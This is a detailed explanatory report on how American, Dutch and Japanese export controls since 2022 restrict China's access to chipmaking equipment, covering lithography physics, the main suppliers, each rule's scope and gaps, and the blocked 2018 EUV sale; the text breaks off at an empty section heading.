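# Export controls on chipmaking equipment for China since 2022 and how long they hold

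## How chips are printed and why the machines can be controlled

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require a company to get a government licence before selling certain machines abroad. Since October 2022 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used them to keep China from buying the machines that make the most advanced computer chips, including those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The three governments keep lists of restricted machines, buyers and uses, and the United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The best-known machines on the lists come from ASML, a Dutch company that dominates lithography, the step that uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon.

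Machines are easier to control than the chips they make. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that US companies would produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds that year, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. A chip also fits in a pocket, while an advanced lithography machine costs up to several hundred million dollars and needs regular attention from its maker's engineers, so the maker knows where it is, at least at first.

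### From blank wafer to finished chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across in modern chip factories, or fabs. Chipmakers build the circuit up in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one.

A deposition machine first lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a material that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a mask, a master copy of the pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. It exposes one small area at a time, shifting the wafer until the pattern covers it. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist and open gaps in it, and reactive gases etch away the film beneath the gaps. The fab may also fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining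 resist. Between steps, cleaning machines remove residue and particles, and inspection machines measure the result and look for defects. ASML says the whole process takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

Small errors matter because they compound over many steps. If a chip needs 500 steps and each step leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips unharmed, about 61 per cent survive to the end. At 99.5 per cent per step, about 8 per cent survive. These figures are invented, and real steps differ in how much damage they do, but the example shows why a fab will pay a great deal for a machine only slightly better than its rival. The share of working chips on a wafer is called the yield. One cause of low yield is poor overlay, which means that a layer does not line up with the one beneath.

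Five companies sell most of the equipment for this cycle, with a joint share that the House Select Committee on the CCP estimated at 80 to 85 per cent:

| Company | Home | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, with about 83 per cent of that market; some inspection |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most steps except lithography and resist coating |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
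| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, a market researcher's ranking, lists these five as the top suppliers in both 2024 and 2025. It puts the whole market at $136.2 billion in 2025, up 13 per cent from the year before. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* also lists the same five as the leaders.

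Some steps in chipmaking have more competing equipment suppliers than others. In *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, an analyst's newsletter, Castellano (2026) describes deposition as the largest and most diversified of the markets, while lithography is close to a monopoly and KLA dominates inspection. The Dutch government can therefore block sales of the best lithography machines largely by itself. An American ban on etching or deposition machines achieves little if Tokyo Electron fills the orders, so the US needs Japan's cooperation.

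### What light can resolve

Lithography gets most of the attention because it sets how fine a pattern the fab can start from. Light spreads out as it leaves the mask, and optics that catch too little of it blur neighbouring lines into one another. Engineers express the limit in a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

**smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture**

In a row of evenly spaced lines, the pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The half-pitch is half of that, roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The remaining factor, k1, covers everything else that affects sharpness. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* gives the example of controlling how light strikes the mask. Chipmakers also use software to predict how the image will distort, then correct the mask in advance.

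ASML puts the lower limit of k1 at 0.25. This limit comes from the way light forms stripes. Printing a row of lines requires at least two beams to cross at the wafer, and the stripes are finest when the beams arrive from opposite edges of the lens. The stripes then repeat at a distance equal to the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. Half of that distance is the wavelength divided by four times the numerical aperture, which is the formula with k1 at 0.25. Better resist or software cannot get a single exposure of such lines below this limit.

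Two kinds of machine matter most for advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the immersion type use light of 193 nanometres, a nanometre being a millionth of a millimetre, and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. With water it reaches 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. With k1 at its floor for immersion DUV and at about 0.3 for EUV, the formula gives:

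- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

If anything, the comparison favours DUV, because it assumes a DUV process with no room left to improve. At equal k1, the EUV machine prints lines about three and a half times as fine. ASML's newer EUV model has a numerical aperture of 0.55, which gives a half-pitch of about 7 nanometres at the same k1 of 0.3. ASML expects that model to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

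An immersion machine therefore cannot print lines closer than about 72 nanometres, centre to centre, in one exposure, whereas a standard EUV machine can print them about 25 nanometres apart. A grid three times as fine in both directions has about nine times as many points in the same area. Real chips gain less, because many of their layers are coarser than the finest one.

The limit applies only to a single exposure. A fab without EUV can still make a finer layer through multiple patterning, which uses several exposures or several rounds of deposition and etching. This takes more masks and machine time and creates more opportunities for misalignment. Advanced chips are therefore physically possible without EUV, but laborious to make. ASML markets EUV as a way to replace several exposures with one, with fewer steps and better yield. DUV systems still print most layers in microchips, and fabs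 use both kinds of machine on the same chip, so a shortage of immersion DUV machines would hurt even a chipmaker with EUV.

The names of chip generations, or nodes, such as "7-nanometre" and "3-nanometre", are labels, not measurements of the printed pattern. Standard EUV machines print at a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres, as calculated above, yet they are used for nodes with much smaller numbers. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) takes the names literally, stating that each transistor in a 5-nanometre chip measures 5 nanometres. Within one company's range, a smaller number normally means a denser and more efficient chip. The number is at best a rough guide to sophistication, which is how the House Select Committee on the CCP treats it.

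### Why so few companies can build them

The machines can be controlled partly because they take so much money and time to develop. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and had more than 16,000 people working on it. EUV alone took 17 years and €6 billion of research before ASML could sell it at scale, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A large state could afford the €6 billion but would find it harder to shorten the 17 years, although a latecomer at least knows that EUV works and can learn from existing machines, patents and former employees.

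ASML also buys about 80 per cent of its machines' content, by cost, from outside, and has some 900 suppliers of parts and modules. The most important is the German optics company Zeiss. The core of a lithography machine is a series of dozens of lenses or, for EUV, mirrors, because glass absorbs EUV light. Each must sit within a nanometre of its proper place, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Every ASML lithography system since the late 1980s has used Zeiss optics, and Zeiss is the sole supplier. ASML warned in its 2024 annual report, as quoted by the House committee, that a prolonged loss of those optics would in effect stop its business. A country that wants its own lithography machine therefore also needs its own supplier of comparable optics, and a government that wants to stop it can restrict components as well as complete machines.

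A new toolmaker also needs a chipmaker willing to risk its yield on an unproven tool, because toolmakers improve a machine by watching it run day and night in a fab that makes chips for sale. Few chipmakers work at the frontier. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers in 2019 that had or planned capacity at the 180-nanometre node or below, but only three at 5 nanometres. Chinese toolmakers have an advantage over other newcomers, because Chinese fabs that cannot buy the foreign machine have a reason to put up with the domestic one.

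The established suppliers keep their own staff in customers' factories. ASML employs around 10,000 customer support staff. Upgrades and maintenance for installed machines brought it €8.2 billion in 2025, as heise online's *Lithography systems* reported, out of total sales of €32.7 billion. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes toolmakers helping to plan facilities, install equipment, train staff and solve problems on the production line. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 some even did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Full service therefore passes some of the toolmakers' skill to the buyer, and a fab that loses it loses access to that skill as well as to spare parts.

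About 95 per cent of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, which casts some doubt on a forecast that Khan and Flynn made in 2020. They expected that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling China equipment for nodes of 45 nanometres and below, China's existing machines would gradually reach the end of their lives. Its share of world chip capacity would then fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when adjusted for chip quality. The rules of October 2022 were narrower than that proposal, so the forecast has not been tested. The ASML figure suggests that wear alone would take a long time to put a fab out of operation, but most of the machines it covers have ASML's support, so it is little guide to how long they would run without it.

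### Capability, volume and cost

An export control on machines can limit a chipmaker in several ways, and when one of these limits stops working, it is easy to assume wrongly that the others have too.

Capability is whether China can make a given chip or machine at all. The evidence is fairly clear-cut, because someone can buy a phone, open it and examine the chip. A single working example proves capability, so by this measure a control can appear to fail overnight.

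Making one working chip doesn't show that China can make a million. Volume, the number of chips it can make, depends on how many machines it has, how many wafers each machine can process and how many times each wafer has to pass through them. Outsiders have to estimate most of these figures.

Cost and yield describe how well China can make a chip. A fab that uses more steps spends more on each wafer and usually discards more of its chips. Companies guard their yields, so published figures are often guesses. A government that wants the chips badly enough can also cover the losses for years.

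Export controls can cut a fab's output and raise its costs without stopping it from making a given chip. For example, an invented fab starts 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large chips on each, and half of the chips work, so it makes 300,000 good chips. If it loses its best lithography machines, the extra exposures halve the number of wafers to 5,000, and the yield drops to 30 per cent. The fab still makes the same chip, so the control has failed on capability. But it makes only 90,000 good chips a month, and if its running costs stay the same, each one costs more than three times as much.

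Each of these effects can end at a different time. A fab can raise its volume by adding machines while its yield stays poor, or improve its yield through practice without adding any. A Chinese fab may also reach a node that a control was meant to block and still be no closer to the leaders, who have moved on to the next one. Reaching a particular node is enough for some military uses, but the gap with the leaders probably matters more in a contest over AI computing power.

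### Denying a machine or keeping the buyer dependent

Governments control these machines for two reasons. One is denial, which means keeping China from getting the machines or what they make. The other is dependence, which means keeping China in need of something that other countries can withhold, so that they can use the threat of withholding it as leverage. These aims can conflict because a customer stays dependent only if sales continue, and denial ends the sales.

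Khan and Flynn proposed that the allies deny China the machines, so that it had to import its advanced chips. The allies would keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial use but refuse sales to the military and the surveillance agencies. They warned that without the commercial sales, which were essential to the plan, Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese fabs. In October 2022 Washington restricted the most advanced AI chips as well as the machines, which gave up part of China's dependence on imported chips that the plan was meant to preserve.

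*Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient*, a 2025 opinion article in RealClearMarkets, leans much further towards selling. It calls for selective licences with conditions attached, arguing that shutting China out speeds up its drive for self-sufficiency and leaves the United States unable to see what China is developing. The article compares access to chips with access to the dollar payment system, but the comparison suits chips better than chipmaking machines. Chip buyers have to come back for the next generation, whereas machine buyers can run their machines for decades and study them in the meantime. They still need parts and service, though, which a supplier can later withhold.

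CSIS doubts that selling China chipmaking equipment would keep it dependent on foreign suppliers. China set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, well before the modern controls. It also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States never restricted sales of those machines. The study concedes that controls strengthened China's wish to be independent, especially after April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips. In 2019, before any significant US control applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full-time. This supports the view that Chinese firms would have sought substitutes whatever Washington did next, but it also shows that cutting off one company was enough to prompt other customers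 to look for alternatives. CSIS responds that wanting to replace a machine doesn't give China the ability to build it, and that policy should make building it as expensive and complicated as possible.

The House Select Committee on the CCP takes that reasoning furthest. It argues that narrow controls help Chinese toolmakers, who can replace the few banned machines while foreign suppliers keep the rest of the fab running, then work through the remaining tools one at a time. A broad ban, it says, would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer working fabs to learn in. The committee also worries that if China could make its own advanced chips and machines, the United States and its allies could no longer deter it by threatening to cut off either. But the committee's own proposal would immediately use up much of the threat to cut off machines. That trade is sensible only if the threat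 would have weakened even under narrower controls.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly China could produce a substitute, which varies by machine. The committee reported that Chinese toolmakers had gained market share mainly outside lithography, and that as of October 2025 China had yet to produce a commercially viable DUV or EUV machine. A ban delays China a great deal when a replacement is many years away, and it prompts China to build little that it wasn't already trying to build. When Chinese firms can nearly match a tool, a ban causes less delay and gives them the customers they need to finish developing their own.

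## The American, Dutch and Japanese rules from 2022 to 2026

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. A sale needs one only if the item falls under the agency's Export Administration Regulations and a rule in them covers that kind of item, buyer or use. The Netherlands and Japan have simpler laws that reach less far. The three sets of rules began on different dates and have never covered quite the same machines.

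The American regulations cover anything made in the United States or shipped from there. They can also cover a machine made elsewhere if controlled American content makes up more than a certain share of its value. This share, called the de minimis threshold, is normally 25 per cent for goods going to China. Even a machine with no American parts can be covered if it is the product of American technology or software. A foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to such goods, but only for the items, destinations, buyers or uses that it specifies.

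### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips. It required exporters to get a licence to send certain machines to any buyer in China. One entry covered machines that fill narrow gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave voids no larger than 3 nanometres. The drafting was too broad in places. A commenter pointed out that chipmakers had deposited tungsten in this way for more than two decades, at nodes of 90 nanometres and above. BIS narrowed the entry a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

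For everything not on that list, the 2022 rule relied on an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the regulations, however ordinary, if it knows or has reason to know that the item will help make chips at an advanced fab in China. A fab counts as advanced if it makes any of these:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat
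- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

An exporter that cannot find out what a fab makes still needs a licence to send it chipmaking machines, materials, software or technology. A similar clause covers items for producing chipmaking equipment in China, so an American company needs a licence to sell components for such equipment to a Chinese toolmaker.

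The end-use control applies to a facility, so a company with both an advanced fab and an older one can still buy unlisted machines for the older one, but someone has to make sure they stay there. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese chipmakers might resell part or all of a production line to a firm making military products. BIS replied that such transfers already needed its permission, and that suppliers typically keep staff on site to help run the machines. While they are there, these staff provide some assurance that the machines have not been moved.

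American engineers can also help a Chinese fab without exporting anything from the United States. BIS restricted this with a US persons rule, which covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies wherever they work. They need a licence to ship, arrange the shipment of, or service an item that falls outside the regulations if this would help an advanced Chinese fab. BIS based the rule on an older power to restrict help with weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that China's policy of joining its civilian and military industries makes it hard for a supplier to know where a chip will end up.

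The controls on machines took effect on the day of release, the US persons rule on 12 October, and most of the rest on 21 October. Exporters could still send goods under the old rules if the goods were already at the dock or on their way to a port on 7 October and were exported by 7 November. For advanced Chinese fabs, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning that it expects to refuse applications. It considers applications case by case when the fab belongs to a company based in the United States or certain allied countries. BIS expected about 50 extra applications a year for the listed machines and 25 under the end-use controls on chipmaking, compared with 1,600 for chips and computers, possibly because companies that expect a refusal are less likely to apply.

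The Entity List is a separate control that names particular organisations. Sending them any item subject to the regulations usually requires a licence, and BIS states how it will judge applications for each organisation. The October 2022 rule applied a new foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Most were supercomputing centres, universities, AI companies and chip designers, so this part of the rule had little effect on the supply of machines to fabs.

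Many companies complained that the United States had acted alone. They argued that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts and that foreign rivals would take the orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in October 2023 that it couldn't wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees on common lists of sensitive goods. A little over a year later, BIS conceded part of the point, reporting in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese entities of concern had continued to buy machines made outside the United States.

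### Japan and the Netherlands in 2023

Japan's restrictions took effect on 23 July 2023, nine and a half months after the American ones. The economy ministry had released a draft on 31 March and the final text on 23 May. The rules require licences for 23 categories of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The order does not name China, but exporters need individual approval to sell there, while they can use a simplified licence for 42 friendly countries and regions. This breadth of categories matches the product range of Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment for most of these steps.

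The Dutch order appeared on 30 June 2023 in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and took effect on 1 September. It too applies to every destination outside the European Union (EU). The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls it country-neutral. The order covers several deposition machines, the protective films for EUV masks, and lithography machines. The government had withheld a licence to ship EUV machines to China since 2019, so the new lithography restriction was on immersion DUV machines.

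A DUV machine needs a licence under the 2023 order if it meets two tests. One is that its smallest printable feature, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25, is 45 nanometres or less. Advanced immersion machines meet this test at about 36 nanometres, but dry machines using the same 193-nanometre light do not, because the formula gives them 48 nanometres at best.

Newer and older immersion machines share the same light and numerical aperture, so the Dutch order uses overlay to separate them. To be covered, a machine must be able to align a new pattern to within 1.50 nanometres of one the same machine printed earlier. Overlay is a sensible measure because multiple patterning depends on it. According to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, ASML confirmed that it would need licences for its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. Its NXT:1970i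 and NXT:1980i fell just outside the limit. The report also names ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, as affected.

The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year afterwards, covering a small part of the affected companies' product range. Exporters must identify the final user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the machine is for. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

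### October 2023 and the older immersion machines

The second American rule appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. BIS added more machines to the countrywide list, including equipment for growing crystal layers and for very selective etching. It judged that, with limited exceptions, the added machines were useful only for making logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-flat transistors. The argument for controlling them countrywide is that if only advanced fabs have a use for a machine, the government doesn't have to find out which fab is buying it. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Belarus, partly to see where machines were going.

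Some of the changes eased restrictions on companies. A temporary licence, valid until the end of 2025, gave toolmakers in the United States and allied countries time to find parts suppliers outside China and the other embargoed countries. American toolmakers evidently depended on some Chinese parts. BIS also revised the US persons rule so that it would not unduly prevent Americans from working for companies based in the United States or close allies.

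The most disputed change concerned immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which in practice meant the NXT:1970i and 1980i. For these machines, BIS cut the de minimis threshold from 25 per cent to zero, so a single controlled American component was enough to require an American licence if the machine was for an advanced fab. The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list, so the United States was in effect controlling these Dutch machines until the Netherlands did.

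On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for shipping two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Chinese fabs had bought heavily before the end of 2023, so the withdrawal applied only to outstanding deliveries.

The Netherlands took over export control of the two older models on 7 September 2024. The amendment, published in the Staatscourant the day before as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), added the overlay range above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Companies had one day's notice, compared with two months in 2023, which left almost no time for last-minute shipments. The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards. The Dutch requirement covers older fabs as well as advanced ones, whereas the US zero threshold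 applied only to machines for advanced fabs. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* therefore overstates the US restriction when it describes the two models as already blocked for Chinese customers. The Government of the Netherlands said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge each application on its merits, so the requirement is not a ban.

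### December 2024: foreign machines and named factories

BIS released its third package on 2 December 2024. The package added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). Some of the added organisations made or could make advanced chips, while others made chipmaking equipment. A companion rule created eight new categories of controlled goods and revised another eight, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the changes to the equipment controls.

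The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need beside the processor. This control on a product reinforces the controls on machines, because a Chinese company that gets its processors from a domestic fab still can't make competitive AI chips without HBM. HBM is made from DRAM chips, and BIS changed its definition of advanced DRAM at the same time.

The companion rule introduced two foreign direct product rules for machines made abroad. The first covers the more advanced tools on the countrywide list when they go to China or another embargoed country. The second covers a much longer list of equipment and parts, but only in transactions involving organisations marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* counts nine newly listed organisations and seven existing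 ones with this mark. The second rule also applies if the seller knows that its part will go into equipment that a marked organisation has made, bought or ordered.

These rules are broad because of how they treat the chips inside a machine. They cover a foreign tool if it contains a chip from a plant that uses certain kinds of American equipment. BIS found such equipment so common that it tells exporters to presume that any chip qualifies. The rules are therefore presumed to cover any listed machine with even one chip in its control unit, and probably every modern chipmaking machine has one.

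The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then exempted the main American allies. Neither rule generally applies to machines exported from a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, unless the exporter belongs to a company based in China or another embargoed country. Exports from Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia have no such blanket exemption. For the advanced tools, a government can also free its exporters from the American requirement by adopting equivalent controls. BIS justified the exemption by noting that the listed governments belong to international control arrangements and have the authority to control key equipment. They may not use that authority, and the exemption holds even where a listed ally has no equivalent control.

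### Upgrades, inspection and the European list in 2025

The next Dutch additions took effect on 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published on 15 January, added cleaning machines, more kinds of deposition equipment, inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less, and certain machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometre. ASML sells some inspection equipment, which earlier Dutch orders had not covered.

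Two of the additions affect machines that China already has. Equipment that raises the number of wafers an immersion machine can process per hour by at least 1 per cent now needs a licence, as does software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks. Otherwise, a fab could have increased its output by buying upgrades for its existing machines instead of more scanners.

On 15 November 2025 the Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less became EU-wide, after the European Commission added them to the EU's common list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the range from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres as a national control, along with the throughput upgrades and inspection machines. Moving a machine within the EU does not count as an export under the Dutch orders. If a fab in another member state sells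 a used NXT:1980i to China, the Dutch licence requirement does not apply, and it is up to that state's government to require one. This matters mainly for second-hand machines, because ASML delivers its new ones from the Netherlands.

### The affiliates rule and its suspension

Until September 2025 the Entity List generally did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries of listed organisations, so a listed company could set up or buy another firm and order equipment through it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tried to stop this with a rule that extends the restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, directly or through other firms. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

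The agency issued the rule on 29 September 2025 with immediate effect, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). It stayed in force for six weeks. After presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the White House announced on 1 November that it would suspend the rule for a year from 10 November. In return, China agreed to suspend the export controls on rare earths that it had announced on 9 October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China dominates the supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The deal showed that the United States would give up an export control under enough pressure, at least temporarily.

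The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule is therefore not in force in early December 2026 and will return in January unless BIS acts again. A complex machine can take more than two months to build, so a supplier taking an order from an unlisted subsidiary today has to allow for both outcomes.

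BIS issued another rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, but it is not mainly aimed at chipmaking equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes restrictions on data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and on advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule also gives fabs and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not restricted. That makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, so they depend more on Chinese fabs and the equipment in them.

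| Measure | Announced or published | In effect | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | Some machines for all of China; all items under US rules for advanced fabs; work by US persons | Most Dutch and Japanese machines |
| Japanese order | 31 March 2023 (draft), 23 May 2023 (final) | 23 July 2023 | 23 categories of equipment | Machines outside the categories |
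| Dutch order | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less (NXT:2000i and later); some deposition | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| US rule | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | More machines countrywide; NXT:1970i and 1980i for advanced fabs | The same two models for older fabs |
| Dutch licence withdrawal | 1 January 2024 | By the same date | Some shipments of NXT:2050i and 2100i | Machines already delivered |
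| Dutch extension | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Dry DUV machines; most inspection |
| US package | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, with most equipment changes from 31 December | 140 more listed organisations; foreign machines containing chips; HBM | Most exports from exempt allies |
| Dutch additions | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Inspection, cleaning, more deposition, throughput upgrades | Equipment below the technical limits |
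| US affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 29 September to 10 November 2025; suspended to 10 January 2027 | Firms at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations | Firms with smaller listed stakes |
| EU list | 8 September 2025 | 15 November 2025 | Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, from any member state | Overlay above 1.50 nm, still a Dutch control |

### Where the three regimes do not match

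The Dutch and Japanese orders rely mainly on lists of equipment. The government can refuse the sale of a listed machine to any Chinese buyer, including one that makes simple chips for cars, but the orders do not stop the sale of an unlisted machine, even to the most advanced fab in China. American law adds the end-use control and the Entity List to its own product list, so an American company may be unable to sell such a fab anything. If a Chinese fab on the Entity List wants an ordinary etching machine, for example, Applied Materials would need a licence and should expect a refusal. A Japanese rival can generally fill the order if its machine lies outside Japan's 23 categories and contains less than 25 per cent controlled American content. The American company then loses the sale, with little effect on the fab.

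The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of this gap from the start. In 2023 it summarised a comment pointing out that no ally had placed similar end-use controls on its own nationals. It responded by adjusting its US persons rule and did not dispute the point. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 could have closed most of the gap, but BIS exempted the countries where the leading foreign toolmakers are based. It presumably did so to keep the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, which it needs for the machines they do control.

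The American and Dutch rules also differ on servicing. An American supplier needs a licence to send even a spare part to an advanced Chinese fab, because the end-use control covers every item under the regulations and allows no general exceptions. The Dutch orders cover specially designed parts, software and technology for listed machines when they leave the Netherlands, but they do not list repair work. An engineer in China who fixes a machine with parts already stored there may therefore not be exporting anything. Techzine reports that Dutch policy departed from Washington's several times under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who left office in 2024, but that this affected only ASML's freedom to maintain and repair machines in China. The proposed MATCH Act in the US Congress would address this gap.

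The American rules on parts depend on what the buyer does with them. Since October 2022 they have covered components for Chinese toolmakers, specialised or not. The Dutch list covers parts only if they are specially designed for a machine on the list. A general-purpose valve, pump or motor needs no Dutch licence on that basis, although a Chinese toolmaker may need it as much as the specialised parts. Banning finished machines while controlling components more loosely suits a country that is trying to build its own machines.

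### What companies can still sell in late 2026

As of early December 2026, much equipment can still be sold to China without a special licence. ASML can sell its dry DUV machines, which are not subject to any Dutch overlay limit. The Dutch list also excludes immersion machines with an overlay worse than 2.40 nanometres, though these are old models. American companies can supply etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines that are not on the countrywide list if the buyer is not on the Entity List and its fab stays within the logic, DRAM and NAND thresholds. Dutch and Japanese companies can sell unlisted equipment more freely, subject to the limits on American content.

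Companies can also sell many restricted machines legally with a licence. The Netherlands can approve an NXT:1980i for a Chinese fab that makes older chips. BIS reviews licence applications for at least some of its listed machines case by case if the buyer would trigger no other control, and it can approve equipment for foreign-owned fabs in China. Officials therefore have a good deal of discretion, and two governments that restrict the same machine can reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

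Until 10 January 2027, unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies can buy unlisted equipment, unless they run an advanced fab or the seller knows that the equipment is for the parent. The December 2024 rule does not require a new licence when a company moves a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the fab for which the supplier originally exported it. BIS treats the move as the last step of the original export, so a fab that took delivery before the rule applied can install the machine years later.

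## The ban on EUV machines and China's prototype

The ban on EUV machines, the oldest and strictest of these controls, began with a single order. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to a Nikkei report cited in Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. ASML has never named the customer. The Dutch government granted an export licence, and American officials then tried to stop the sale.

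### The licence that ran out

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) gives the fullest account of the American effort to stop the sale. American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves, and the Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American content exceeded the 25 per cent threshold. It did not, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch. Defence officials from the two countries met several times. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte during a visit in June 2019, and on 18 July the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

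The licence expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government granted no new one in the following eight weeks, when it would normally have considered a renewal, and the $150 million machine never left for China.

Much of this comes from unnamed officials, but the main points have other support. The expiry date is in a public Dutch database. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reports that the American ambassador confirmed in January 2020 that the United States wanted to discourage such exports. The Dutch government would not discuss the case, so it is an inference from the timing, though a fairly safe one, that American pressure decided it.

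The refusal needed no new rule, because the Wassenaar Arrangement's common lists already covered lithography equipment. It has held ever since. In a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which Daily Sabah published as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML said it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so it evidently doesn't count the 2018 order as a sale.

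A single EUV machine would have let SMIC start learning the process in about 2019 and let Chinese engineers study a complete, working example, though it would not have been enough to equip a fab. The ban prevented both. It left immersion DUV machines on sale, and SMIC later used those to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV.

### How an EUV machine works

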